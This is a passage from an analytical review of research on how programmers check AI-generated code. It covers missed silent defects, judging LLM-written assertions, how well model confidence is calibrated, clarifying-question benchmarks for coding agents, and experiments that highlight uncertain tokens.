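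Participants' confidence was a very poor indicator of whether they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to resolve the defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. After the researchers showed participants their first-round results, average confidence across all tasks with a silent defect, resolved or not, fell only from 4.17 to 4.09.

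Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful. Sixteen people resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved. Such self-reports can be wrong, as they were for the airline pilots who remembered evidence that had never existed, but comparing each programmer's ratings across tasks may still be informative.

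Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. People who found a defect usually spent some of the extra time repairing it, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes of reading would have been enough to find the others.

### Where the checking broke down

Nearly all the programmers did some checking of their own. For each of the 71 tasks that contained a silent defect, Dissanayake and colleagues traced the checking to the point where it succeeded or failed.

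| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way, such as by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |
| Resolved the defect | 28 |

The most common problem was not knowing what to test. In the billing task, rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal the missing refunds. To catch the error, a participant had to think of entering a charge and an equal refund, then notice that the total wasn't zero. Many participants asked the agent to check its own work without telling it what to look for.

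In the second round, people did additional checks about as often as in the first (91% of tasks), but they recognized the defect more often, in 54.3% of tasks, up from 30.6%. Seeing their results between rounds may have taught them what kind of mistake to expect, or they may have improved with practice. Every participant saw their results, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

A flag might help most by showing the programmer what to test. If the agent had flagged its handling of refunds as uncertain, some of the people who reran the supplied example would probably have tried a refund instead. But the agent can only do this if it can identify refunds as the uncertain part.

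### After a visible failure

Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times when they had checked too little. One said that an AI's citation of a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". The experiment tested how long such an effect lasts. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects when the defect came in the task right after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

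If this difference is real, a single good result is enough to make people careless again. But the 11 tasks came from only six people, and for them the silent defect always came in the last task of a round, when they may have been tired or in a hurry. The tasks also varied in difficulty. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this, and they call it suggestive.

A broader comparison found no effect. Participants resolved 38.9% of silent defects that came before the visible failure and 40% of those that came after it. This comparison has a problem too, because the "before" group apparently includes tasks from the second round, when every participant had already met a visible failure in the first. The published counts also don't quite match the 40% figure, since 12 and 1 add up to 13 of 35 tasks, or 37%.

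Even a solid result here would be only indirect evidence about flags. A failed check shows that the code is wrong, whether or not the agent was uncertain about it, and the programmer can't hand in the work until the problem is fixed, whereas a flag means only that a choice might be wrong. The two could even have opposite effects on how carefully programmers check the rest of the code. A failed check is a reason to check everything, because it shows that the agent makes mistakes without detecting them, while a flag is a reason to check less, because it suggests that the agent does detect its mistakes.

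The experiment also measured what happened in the next task, whereas shifted trust mostly concerns other choices in the same code change. None of the functions was designed to have both a visible failure and a silent defect. An experimenter could adapt the design by giving every participant a function with one flagged and one unflagged error, and hiding the flag from half of them. With a normal catch rate of 39%, about 90 people per group, each reviewing one function, would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 20%.

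### Judging generated assertions

Some researchers hope that programmers can read a short statement of what an assistant's code should do instead of reading all of the code. One such statement is an assertion, a line that raises an error if some condition doesn't hold. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions with assertions that language models had written. Two-thirds of the programmers were professional developers. The functions were correct, but half of the assertions were wrong.

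Participants recognized 73.9% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49.0% of the wrong ones as wrong, with similar confidence in both cases. They rejected wrong assertions about twice as often as correct ones, so they weren't simply guessing. But almost all of them missed certain mistakes. For a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, 92% accepted the correct assertion and only 10% spotted the wrong one, which failed when an element appeared twice in the first list.

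People who spotted a wrong assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who accepted one took 97 seconds. These times are clearer evidence than those from the agent experiment that people who miss errors spend less time checking, because nobody had to repair anything. They still don't show that the people who missed errors were complacent. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that people may lean toward accepting an AI's work, or that a wrong logical statement may be harder to recognize than a correct one. To distinguish between these explanations, an experimenter could show the same assertions to a second group and say that a person had written them.

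Most of the assertions also came with a comment describing what they checked. Accurate comments didn't improve people's judgments. When a comment left out part of what the assertion checked, people were less accurate than with an accurate comment and more confident than with no comment. These comments described the code without expressing doubt about it, so they weren't flags. But they suggest a risk that a written flag explaining one part of the code might make people feel they understand the rest.

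Ten other programmers thought aloud while judging assertions. They tended to do well when they could compare an assertion with the function's description piece by piece, and one noticed a missing condition this way. Programmers can use this method to find only errors that contradict something in writing. Nobody wrote down that the password link should work only once, so programmers would probably have more trouble catching this kind of error than the ones in these experiments.

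### Planted errors as a measure of attention

In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 55 students in a first-year Java course a code completion tool that suggested one line at a time. They occasionally made it suggest an incorrect line, such as one that lowered a counter when the program needed to raise it. The students didn't know about these attention checks, and failed one if they accepted the incorrect line.

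Students who accepted a larger share of suggestions with the Tab key failed more checks, with a correlation of 0.73. Part of this correlation is built into the measure, because someone who accepts everything will accept the planted lines too. It would be better to test whether each student accepted planted lines less often than ordinary ones. Students who looked at suggestions for longer tended to fail fewer checks, but this correlation was weak (−0.26).

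Failing the checks was also only weakly correlated with how well the finished program worked (−0.17). The tool recorded a failure whenever a student accepted a bad line and didn't change it immediately, so some students who failed may have corrected the line later. Planted errors in a completion tool therefore measure how much attention programmers pay to code when they accept it, and they may have good reasons to accept it first and read it afterwards.

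Despite these problems, planted errors are hard to replace, because the researcher knows where they are and can show the same ones to people with and without flags. But people may suspect that errors have been planted. After seeing the first-round results, one participant in *Looks Fine to Me* thought that "there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly.

Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than an assistant's own mistakes. Kaufman and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using wrong assertions that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had produced, but current models probably make different mistakes.

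### Less secure code

Researchers can also study over-reliance by comparing people who use an assistant with people who don't. In an early experiment, Neil Perry and colleagues gave security-related tasks to 47 students and professionals. Those who used Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to overestimate how secure it was. According to *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026), certain ways of prompting led to safer code, so how people used the tool was part of the problem.

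Other experiments suggest the first finding is less general than it seemed. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. In an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues, Codex increased critical security bugs by at most 10%. In one by Asare and colleagues, Copilot improved security, but only on more complex problems. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which 44 professional developers each did one Java task with Copilot and another without it. Copilot helped them write working code but made no significant difference to security.

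The finding of overconfidence has held up better. The developers knew that Mousavi and colleagues would evaluate security, yet many didn't recognize that their finished code was insecure. Only two mentioned security in their prompts. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional engineers and watched them use an AI assistant on security-relevant tasks. None of those they observed mentioned security in their first prompt, including some who had just described the relevant dangers in the interview. Like Skitka's students after their training, these engineers knew about the risk, but nothing reminded them of it when they wrote their prompts.

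The security results are weak evidence of how carefully programmers check code, because they depend on both the quality of the assistant's code and the care of the person reviewing it. A better assistant would improve the results even if nobody reviewed its code.

### Programming compared with cockpit monitoring

The older monitoring experiments help predict how programmers will behave only if the monitoring task resembles checking code in the ways that matter. The table compares the two tasks on three points.

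| | Monitoring experiments | Programming experiments | Evidence for the parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing tasks | People missed failures mainly when they had other tasks | People missed many defects with only one task | Analogy: the experiments on missed defects did not vary the number of tasks |
| Error rate | People caught more failures when the automation failed more often | Half of the functions that passed their checks were wrong, as were half of the assertions | Analogy: each experiment used a single error rate |
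| Independent verification | Reliable instruments were usually available | Programmers had to think of a revealing test | Partly tested: in both settings, some people had the evidence and misread it |

In the 1993 monitoring experiment, people whose only task was to watch the gauges caught almost every failure. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* worked on one function at a time, yet they missed 61% of the silent defects. Faults in code may be harder to see than faults on a gauge, but reviewing an AI's work may also amount to two tasks. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) reports that AI assistance increased the workload of understanding code, for small and large pieces of code and for experienced and inexperienced programmers. The suggested reason is that people have to understand the code while comparing the AI's answers with their own understanding.

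Guangrui Fan and colleagues also studied the burden of checking. According to CHI 2026 map's *When Help Hurts*, a review of their paper, 60 people did Python tasks without AI and with three kinds of AI interface. The AI reduced workload, saved time and improved correctness. But stress and fatigue rose from task to task, and the rise was partly explained by a measure of "verification load", which combined signs of checking and repair such as pauses, failed runs and rewritten code. The two experiments had different results on whether AI lowers the overall load, perhaps because one involved understanding code and the other writing it. Programmers under more load probably miss more defects, especially if they supervise several agents at once, but showing this would take an experiment that varies the load and counts the missed defects.

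The error rates in these experiments were far higher than programmers would tolerate at work. Suppose a careful check of one function takes five minutes and always finds any defect. Finding a defect would take ten minutes on average if half the functions were wrong, but over two hours if one in 25 were, and most programmers would stop long before that. May and colleagues found that people monitored more reliable automation less well, so the programming experiments probably overstate how well people would catch rare defects.

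On the other hand, the participants had less reason to care than people at work, which would tend to make them check less. One told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks felt low-stakes. *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026) describes another experiment, in which 16 people had an AI write the code and 11 of them then examined it by hand. So people who let an AI write their code sometimes still check it themselves, at least in a short session.

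Good experience with an assistant may gradually weaken that habit. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025) found that 71 students trusted Copilot more, on average, after using it for ten days. The researchers asked about attitudes but didn't measure checking, and the students also came to believe that Copilot needs a competent programmer working with it. Field records would be needed to show how reviewers behave over months.

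The last difference is how easily people can check the truth for themselves. Skitka's students only had to glance at gauges that were always right. A programmer can run the code, but that shows only what it does, not what it should do. Some participants in *Looks Fine to Me* produced an output that exposed the defect and still missed it, much like the spacecraft students who opened every reading they needed and still accepted the wrong diagnosis. The findings from the two fields are consistent, although the numbers are small.

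Asking the agent to check its own code isn't independent verification either, just as the *Royal Majesty*'s two position estimates weren't independent of each other. Tests that the programmer reviews could be better evidence. In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), people found generated code less demanding to evaluate when the assistant also offered tests for it. But the programmer still has to notice when a test is wrong, and the programmers who judged assertions noticed wrong ones only about half the time. A test with one input and one expected output may be easier to judge than an assertion, which has to hold for every input.

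## Whether a model can tell which of its choices are doubtful

Flags can point programmers to mistakes only if something distinguishes an assistant's wrong choices from its right ones. Language models give signs of uncertainty, but some of those signs are unrelated to mistakes.

### What a model can be uncertain about

A model may be unsure what the user wants. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a task that asks for "the square of A + B", which could mean (A + B)² or A² + B. A model can write either version without a bug, but only the user can settle which one is wanted, even if the model knows its code works. *ClarEval* (2026), another test of coding agents, creates this kind of doubt deliberately by removing a task's goal, leaving out a constraint or using vague terms.

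A model may also be uncertain whether its code is correct, even when the goal is clear. For example, it may be uncertain whether a library counts months from 0 or from 1. The user may be no more certain, but a test or the library's documentation can give the answer.

The remaining kind of uncertainty is harmless variety in how to write the same thing. A model produces code one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and calculates a probability for each. Suppose it writes this for the password link:

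```python
record = find_reset_link(key)
if record is None or record.expires_at < now():
    return show_error()
set_password(record.user, new_password)
```

The model might give the name `record` a probability of only 30%, because `link`, `entry` and `request` would do just as well. It might then write the whole last line with probabilities above 95%, even though the code is missing a line to cancel the link, which can therefore be used again. A tool that highlighted the least probable token would mark the harmless variable name. It couldn't highlight the missing line, because that line has no tokens. At most, the model's probabilities might dip slightly where the line should be.

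Depending on which of these kinds of uncertainty it has, a model should ask the user a question, run a test, or do nothing. One way to tell them apart is to have the model score each one. The prompt in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) makes an agent rate its doubt about the request separately from its confidence in its next action. If its doubt about the request reaches a set level, the agent has to ask the user to clarify.

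### Where a confidence score comes from

Estimating uncertainty from token probabilities takes the least extra computation, because the model calculates them anyway. A tool can average them, multiply them together or take the lowest one. Averaging can hide one very doubtful token among a hundred near-certain ones. Multiplying them makes code look more doubtful the longer it is. Some providers don't reveal token probabilities at all.

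A tool can also prompt the model to rate its confidence. This works with any model, but the rating is also generated text and may be no more reliable than the code.

Another method is to generate several solutions and compare their results on the same input. If the results differ, the request is ambiguous or at least one solution is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the solutions are right, because a model that omits the step that cancels the link in one solution may omit it in all twenty.

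The last option is to train a separate predictor on code that people or tests have already judged. Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, built one that combined a model's confidence with counts of 16 risky code patterns. Such a predictor can catch a dangerous command even when the model's confidence is high. But if code counts as correct whenever it passes tests, the training data will label code with silent defects as correct, and the predictor will learn to give such code high confidence.

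### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that 80% of the choices with a score of 80% are correct. Ranking ability, a separate property, is the chance that a randomly picked correct choice scores higher than a randomly picked wrong one, counting ties as half.

Suppose three assistants each make the same 100 choices and get the same 10 wrong. Eight of the errors are in one group of 20 choices, and two are among the other 80.

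| Assistant | Confidence in the 20 choices | Confidence in the other 80 | Calibrated? | Ranking ability | Errors marked by flagging the 20 least certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | Yes | 50% | 2 on average |
| B | 60% | 97.5% | Yes | 83% | 8 |
| C | 95% | 99% | No, too confident | 83% | 8 |

Assistant A is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every choice the same score, so the score can't help choose which ones to flag. Assistant C overstates its confidence, yet its flags can be as good as B's with the right cutoff. But if the cutoff is 80%, C will never flag anything. How well the scores rank choices from most to least doubtful limits how good the flags can be, and calibration helps with setting the cutoff.

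Assistant A's problem occurs in real measurements. A common way to correct overconfidence is to fit a curve that converts raw scores into observed success rates. This usually leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so it can make C like B but can't help A. If the raw scores contain little information about correctness, the curve gives every output the model's average success rate. Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, call this "bucket collapse" and warn that it makes calibration look excellent.

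### How well confidence matches correctness in code

Spiess and colleagues tested three older models, GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2, on completing lines, writing functions and fixing bugs. They sorted the outputs into bands by confidence and measured the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and the share of correct outputs. For scores based on token probabilities, this error ranged from 9 to 73 percentage points. Among line completions with an average token probability above 90%, only 52% passed their tests.

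Rescaling cut the error from 32 points to 3, averaged over all the scores tested. But measured by squared error, the rescaled scores were at best about 15% more accurate than giving the model's overall success rate every time, and for bug fixing they were hardly better. A rescaling curve fitted to one task could also do badly on another. The curve for line completion made confidence scores for whole functions far worse than no information. A company would therefore need new examples of right and wrong code for each kind of work.

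Averaging probabilities across tokens may have been part of the problem. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, tested 14 open models on 777 bugs, 1,041 security weaknesses and 900 code review comments. Most tokens in the models' revisions had a probability close to 1, so an average hid the few doubtful ones. For bugs, the lowest token probability had a rank correlation of 0.26 to 0.45 with whether the fix exactly matched the human one, compared with 0.13 to 0.39 for scores that covered all the tokens.

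The advantage disappeared for review comments, where scores covering all the tokens ranked the revisions slightly better. Lin and colleagues think this is because a reviewer's comment often allows several good edits, so a low probability may reflect a free choice, as with the variable name above. For security weaknesses, the lowest token probability had little or no correlation (0 to 0.18) with whether a revision would pass an automated security check.

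Even an imperfect ranking can be useful. CodeLlama-70B matched the human fix for about 40% of the bugs. When the researchers rescaled its average token probabilities, no fix scored above 44%, so a team that wanted only the safest fixes could barely tell them from the rest. When the researchers instead used the lowest token probability and fitted a separate curve to each cluster of similar cases, the team could set a cutoff as high as 73% and get fixes that were right about that often. That figure is probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the best settings using the test results. They also tested whether the score predicts that a whole revision is wrong, but a highlight has to mark a doubtful token near the mistake.

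Siddiq and colleagues studied security, where a confident mistake can be especially harmful. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next generated 36,000 solutions to 100 Python tasks, each designed to invite a particular vulnerability. The researchers ran ordinary tests on the code and then tried to exploit it. They counted a solution as secure only if it passed the tests and resisted the attack, and 5% to 17% of solutions did.

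When prompted, the models often gave the other solutions high confidence ratings. Insecure code with a confidence rating of at least 80% made up 33.9% of GPT-4o-mini's solutions, 17.5% of Gemini's and 38.3% of Qwen's. Only about 14% of GPT-4o-mini's solutions were secure, so even if it rated all of those highly, at least 70% of its high-confidence solutions were insecure. Siddiq and colleagues put this share at about a third, but their figure is a share of all its solutions.

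The same study gives lower figures, between 9% and 17%, in a table that compares single functions with whole projects. Either way, the models did much worse on whole projects. On 125 tasks that involved repairing known vulnerabilities in real software, 70% to 83% of the results were confidently insecure code. Some of these failures would be obvious to a programmer, because the researchers also counted a repair as insecure if the project no longer built. But even among repairs that did build, calibration was worse than for single functions.

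None of these studies tested the strongest current models, which may be better at identifying their doubtful choices. Lin and colleagues cite earlier findings that larger models tend to be better calibrated, but that further training to follow instructions often makes calibration worse.

### Whether agents ask when they should

Tests of clarifying questions include more recent models. They measure whether an agent notices that a request is incomplete. This is easier to score than a numerical confidence rating because the researchers know what they removed from the request.

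In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write a vague summary of each of 500 detailed reports of real software problems. Agents received either the full report or the summary. A neutral prompt told them they could ask if anything was unclear, and a strongly worded one told them that asking was critical to success.

| Model | Prompt | Asked when the report was vague | Asked when it was clear |
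|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Neutral | 56% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Strong | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Neutral | 19% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Strong | 90% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Strong | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Either | 0% | 0% |

Llama asked almost as often when nothing was missing, so its 94% is weak evidence that it could tell the difference. Qwen never asked, although it was about as good as Claude Sonnet 4 at solving the fully described problems. Claude Sonnet 4 clearly could tell the difference, but it needed strong encouragement to ask. The summaries were unusually bare, so requests missing only one or two details are probably harder to recognize as incomplete.

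This experiment gave an agent credit for asking any question, so an agent that asked only how long the password link should last would get full marks. *ClarifyCodeBench* is stricter. It removed one to three necessary details from each of 419 programming tasks and recorded the question that would recover each detail. It found that more reasoning improved the models' code but barely helped them notice ambiguity. Performance also fell sharply as the number of missing details grew, and the password request leaves around twenty choices open.

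In *CONTRA*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on this benchmark and added 80 clear tasks, which had no missing details. GPT-5.5 asked only 15.1% of the necessary questions, though 59% of the questions it did ask matched a missing detail. The average for four models was 19.3% of the necessary questions. Claude Code, running the small open model Qwen3.8-27B instead of an Anthropic model, asked 6.3% of the necessary questions and interrupted on 5% of the clear tasks. OpenHands, another agent, asked 8.4% with the same model but interrupted on 32.5%.

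CONTRA is a method for asking better questions. The model lists many possible questions and two plausible answers to each, then writes three programs for each answer. CONTRA keeps a question only if the two sets of programs consistently behave differently on the same input. This filters out differences that don't affect what a program does, such as variable names. It also reduces the risk of mistaking a bug in one program for an ambiguity in the request. Across the four models, CONTRA raised the share of necessary questions asked to 38%, and 45% of its questions matched a missing detail.

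The better questions improved the code surprisingly little. GPT-5.5's final programs passed all their tests on 64.6% of the ambiguous tasks, up from 62.5%. Presumably, the model had guessed many of the missing details correctly or been trained on the original problems.

### The errors that stay unflagged

At any cutoff, the unflagged errors are those in which the assistant was most confident. Programmers will also check the code containing these errors less if the flags lead them to trust unflagged code more. A low average calibration error therefore gives little assurance if the assistant is highly confident in a few serious mistakes.

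Raising the confidence cutoff for flagging code catches more insecure code but also flags more correct code. When Siddiq and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini list possible vulnerabilities before rating its code, the share of confidently insecure solutions fell to about 1% at the settings that made its output most varied. But its average confidence at those settings was only about 15%, so flagging everything below 80% would have marked at least four-fifths of the code. That was reasonable for these tasks, where most of the code was insecure, but programmers would soon ignore flags that frequent in ordinary work.

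The measurements allow a rough test of the condition for flags to help. The table shows how much of the unflagged code programmers must still check to catch as many errors as they would without flags, assuming they check everything the assistant flags. It covers a careful programmer, who would check 60% of the code without flags, and a careless one, who would check 20%. For the security study, it uses the higher of the two sets of figures for single functions.

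| Flag | Sensitivity | Unflagged checking needed, careful programmer | Unflagged checking needed, careless programmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's questions, with Qwen3.8-27B | 6% | 57% | 15% |
| GPT-5.5's questions | 15% | 53% | 6% |
| Questions chosen by CONTRA, four models | 38% | 35% | None |
| GPT-4o-mini's confidence below 80%, single functions | 61% | None | None |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash's confidence below 80%, whole projects | 21% | 49% | None |
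| GPT-4o-mini's confidence below 80%, whole projects | Under 1% | 60% | 20% |

With GPT-5.5's questions, careful programmers can reduce their other checking only very slightly before they do worse than they would without the questions. Careless programmers can stop checking most of the unflagged code they used to check and do no worse. GPT-4o-mini's confidence scores would help both groups on single functions but neither group on whole projects, which are closer to what a coding agent works on.

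These sensitivities are only approximate. For questions, they are shares of missing details rather than of errors, because an agent that guesses a detail correctly makes no error. If agents mostly ask when they would have guessed wrong, their questions prevent more errors than the table suggests. For confidence scores, the errors include code that visibly fails, which programmers would notice without a flag. Siddiq and colleagues found that removing solutions that failed the ordinary tests reduced the calibration error by about a third, but it was still 15 to 29 points. They don't report how many of the remaining vulnerabilities came with high confidence, which matters most for silent defects.

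A separate reviewer can look for choices that a coding assistant didn't mention, which makes flagging less dependent on the assistant's own doubts. Fang and colleagues built a version of CONTRA that does this for Claude Code and tested it with Anthropic's Opus 5 on 40 small changes to real projects. A second run of the model read the request and the finished code, but not the agent's report. The report and the review together listed 262 decisions, including 116 that appeared only in the review and 89 that appeared only in the report. Without the added reviewer, the agent mentioned 70 decisions in its final replies but stated what the request had left unspecified for only 3 of them, so it rarely made clear that a decision was open to question. The researchers didn't count how many of the decisions were mistakes, so a longer list may give programmers more to read without showing them more errors.

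## Experiments that flagged uncertain code

The estimates of how much unflagged code programmers can safely skip assume that they check everything an assistant flags. Only a few experiments show what programmers do when an assistant marks parts of its code, and the most detailed used a model from 2022.

### Highlights on faulty completions

In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues gave 30 employees of a large US technology company three short Python tasks. Each task came with a Codex completion that contained errors. Participants had up to ten minutes per task to correct the code and could run a set of tests at any time. More than half had never used an AI completion tool.

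Each person did one task with no highlights, one with highlights on the tokens that Codex was least likely to generate, and one with highlights on the tokens that programmers were most likely to edit. The researchers randomized the order of the tasks and the kind of highlight used in each.

To predict the edits, the researchers first asked nine other employees to correct the same three completions, with six people working on each. They then highlighted every token that at least four of the six had changed, deleted or turned into a comment. They call this a best case, and a commercial product couldn't do the same, because it wouldn't have six people's corrections of code it had just written. They also adjusted the other kind of highlight to cover about the same amount of code (205 characters, compared with 203), so the amount of highlighting can't explain the different results.

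| | No highlights | Low token probability | Predicted edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, in minutes | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 |
| Highlighted tokens that survived | None highlighted | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| Other tokens that survived | 79.3% | 80.9% | 87.1% |

A token "survived" if the participant left it unchanged. People with edit highlights were significantly faster than people with token-probability highlights, but their advantage over people with no highlights was only marginally significant. The groups did not differ significantly in tests passed, although the group with edit highlights ranked first and the group with token-probability highlights ranked last on all three tasks.

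The ten-minute limit makes both results harder to interpret. About 70% of participants ran out of time when they had no highlights or token-probability highlights, compared with 44% when they had edit highlights. Someone who would have needed twenty minutes counts as having taken ten, so the real differences in time were probably larger. Unfinished programs also tend to fail tests, so the share of tests passed partly measures speed. On two of the tasks, everyone who finished in time passed every test.

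Token-probability highlights hardly changed what people edited. Participants kept these tokens 73.9% of the time when they were highlighted and 76.8% of the time when they weren't. Many of the tokens were correct, since a low probability often means only that the code could be written in several ways. One participant said the highlights were so frequent that they became noise, "so I completely ignored it". It is somewhat reassuring that people don't rewrite correct code just because a tool highlights it, but people who learn to ignore the highlights also won't benefit from the ones that mark real errors.

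Edit highlights changed behavior. People kept the marked tokens 35.3% of the time when they could see the highlights and 53.5% of the time when they couldn't. But even without highlights, people changed almost half of these tokens. The predictor had learned from other programmers' edits, so it mostly marked errors that programmers tend to notice anyway. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that such a predictor would not mark an error that no programmer had caught. This limits how much the highlights can add, as it does for software that marks the easy cancers on a mammogram.

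*Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) instead starts from incorrect generated programs and the smallest repair that fixes each one, then compares ways of estimating which lines and tokens need changing. Such data can include errors that no programmer noticed, though it may still miss silent defects.

### Whether trust shifted to the unhighlighted code

In the last row of the table, 87.1% of the unhighlighted tokens survived when people saw edit highlights, compared with 79.3% of tokens when there were no highlights. The difference is statistically significant. People seem to have changed less of the code that the tool left unmarked, which looks like evidence that their trust shifted.

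However, the 79.3% covers all the code, including the faulty tokens that edit highlights would have marked. People change these tokens most often, which lowers the average. A fair comparison would use the survival rate of the other tokens when nobody saw highlights. Vasconcelos and colleagues don't report that rate, but their averages are enough to estimate it.

The first step is to find what share of the tokens had edit highlights. Call it *h*. With these highlights, 75.3% of all tokens survived, so

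*h* × 35.3 + (1 − *h*) × 87.1 = 75.3,

which gives *h* = 11.8/51.8, or about 22.8%. Without highlights, those same tokens survived 53.5% of the time and all tokens together survived 79.3% of the time. If *r* is the survival rate of the remaining tokens, then

0.228 × 53.5 + 0.772 × *r* = 79.3,

which gives *r* ≈ 86.9%. So people left about 86.9% of these tokens alone without highlights and 87.1% with them. The apparent shift vanishes.

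This estimate is reconstructed from rounded averages and assumes that the highlighted tokens made up the same share of the code in both conditions. That is only roughly true, because random assignment gave the conditions slightly different mixes of tasks, and one task contained most of the highlights. But the estimate doesn't depend much on the exact share. It would be about 86% if the share were 20% instead of 22.8%, and about 88% if it were 25%. For token-probability highlights, the same calculation gives a survival rate for the remaining tokens of about 79.8% when no highlights were shown, compared with 80.9% when they were.

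The reconstruction removes a piece of evidence for shifted trust, but it isn't good evidence against such a shift. Survival rates measure editing, and most of the unhighlighted code needed no edits, so a programmer who read every line carefully would leave mostly the same tokens in place as one who skipped it.

Only one error in the experiment provides direct information about unhighlighted mistakes. In one task, Codex's function converted a number to base 7 but added an extra "0" to every result. The edit highlights marked only that "0". Deleting it made the function pass all the tests, but it still failed on one special case they didn't cover, probably the number zero. This silent defect had no token to highlight, like the missing step that would cancel the password link.

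| Highlights | People who left the defect in | Their average time, in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted edits | 3 of 9 | 6.84 |
| Low token probability | 3 of 10 | 9.05 |
| None | 2 of 11 | 7.53 |

This pattern could arise if people shifted their trust to the highlights. For example, someone might see a single highlight, delete the "0", watch the tests pass and submit the code. Vasconcelos and colleagues think the faster submissions may suggest over-reliance on the highlights, but describe the analysis as exploratory and inconclusive.

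The numbers are far too small to settle the question. Only five people in the edit-highlight and no-highlight groups combined left the defect in. Even if highlights had no effect, at least three of those five would be in the edit-highlight group about 40% of the time by chance. If the true rates were one in three with edit highlights and two in eleven without, an experiment would need roughly 130 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

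The faster submissions are also weak evidence, because the highlight led people straight to the extra "0" and would have saved them time even if they had read the rest of the function as carefully as everyone else. The time limit may also have distorted the comparison, since someone still looking for the first error after ten minutes may never have had the chance to submit code with only the second error.

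In interviews after the tasks, several participants said they had taken the absence of a highlight as a sign that the code was correct. One said, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted". Another noticed that highlights can't point to a missing case. People would have to interpret unflagged code as correct for highlighting to shift their trust toward it, but the interviews don't show that people who think this way catch fewer errors. Earlier experiments also found that what people say about trust poorly predicts how much they check.

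### Highlights that offer alternatives

Several participants complained that they didn't know what to do with a highlight. One couldn't tell whether to delete the highlighted code, add to it or change the whole line. Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues (2025) tested HiLDe, a completion tool that addresses this problem. When the programmer selects a highlighted token, HiLDe lists other code the model could have generated at that point and explains how each option differs. A second model predicts which options would change what the program does, so the tool can avoid highlighting harmless choices such as variable names.

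Sixteen students and two professional engineers each did two tasks with HiLDe and two with a plain assistant that used the same model. The researchers picked tasks where the model tends to make security mistakes, and they tuned HiLDe slightly toward security decisions. They didn't tell participants to focus on security.

Participants' code contained 31% fewer vulnerabilities with HiLDe, an average of 2.67 compared with 3.89. They also looked at each suggestion for 76 seconds before accepting it, instead of 36. Participants deliberately fixed a security problem 42 times, and 71% of those fixes were with HiLDe.

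It isn't clear how much of this benefit came from the highlights. The plain assistant could show up to five complete versions of the code, but it only ever suggested one weak method for storing passwords, and every solution written with it stored them insecurely. HiLDe listed stronger methods and explained why they were stronger. Participants may have done better because they had better options, in which case the same options without highlights might have worked nearly as well, but the experiment had no group that tested this.

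Anaya González and colleagues didn't separate vulnerabilities at highlighted points from those elsewhere, so we can't tell from their total whether trust shifted. One task, an exception to the general improvement, hints that it might have. Participants had to write code that opened a file only if it was inside a permitted folder. HiLDe offered a function that stops a path from climbing out of the folder, and participants often chose it, but a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another location, could still lead outside. Nobody using HiLDe chose the function that also prevents this, while one person using the plain assistant fixed the whole problem after reading the documentation.

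Perhaps choosing a safer option from the list made people feel they had dealt with the problem. But only about nine people did this task with each assistant, and a single success could easily be due to chance. A fair test would be to count how many people looked for further problems after choosing an option.

Participants were about equally confident in their solutions with both assistants (4.4 and 4.5 out of 5). Anaya González and colleagues write that people trusted AI-generated code more after using HiLDe, but the average they give for HiLDe (3.39) is lower than the one for the plain assistant (3.72). If the averages are right, seeing alternatives may have made people more skeptical of generated code in general, which would support the idea that HiLDe restored vigilance.

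### Agents that state their assumptions

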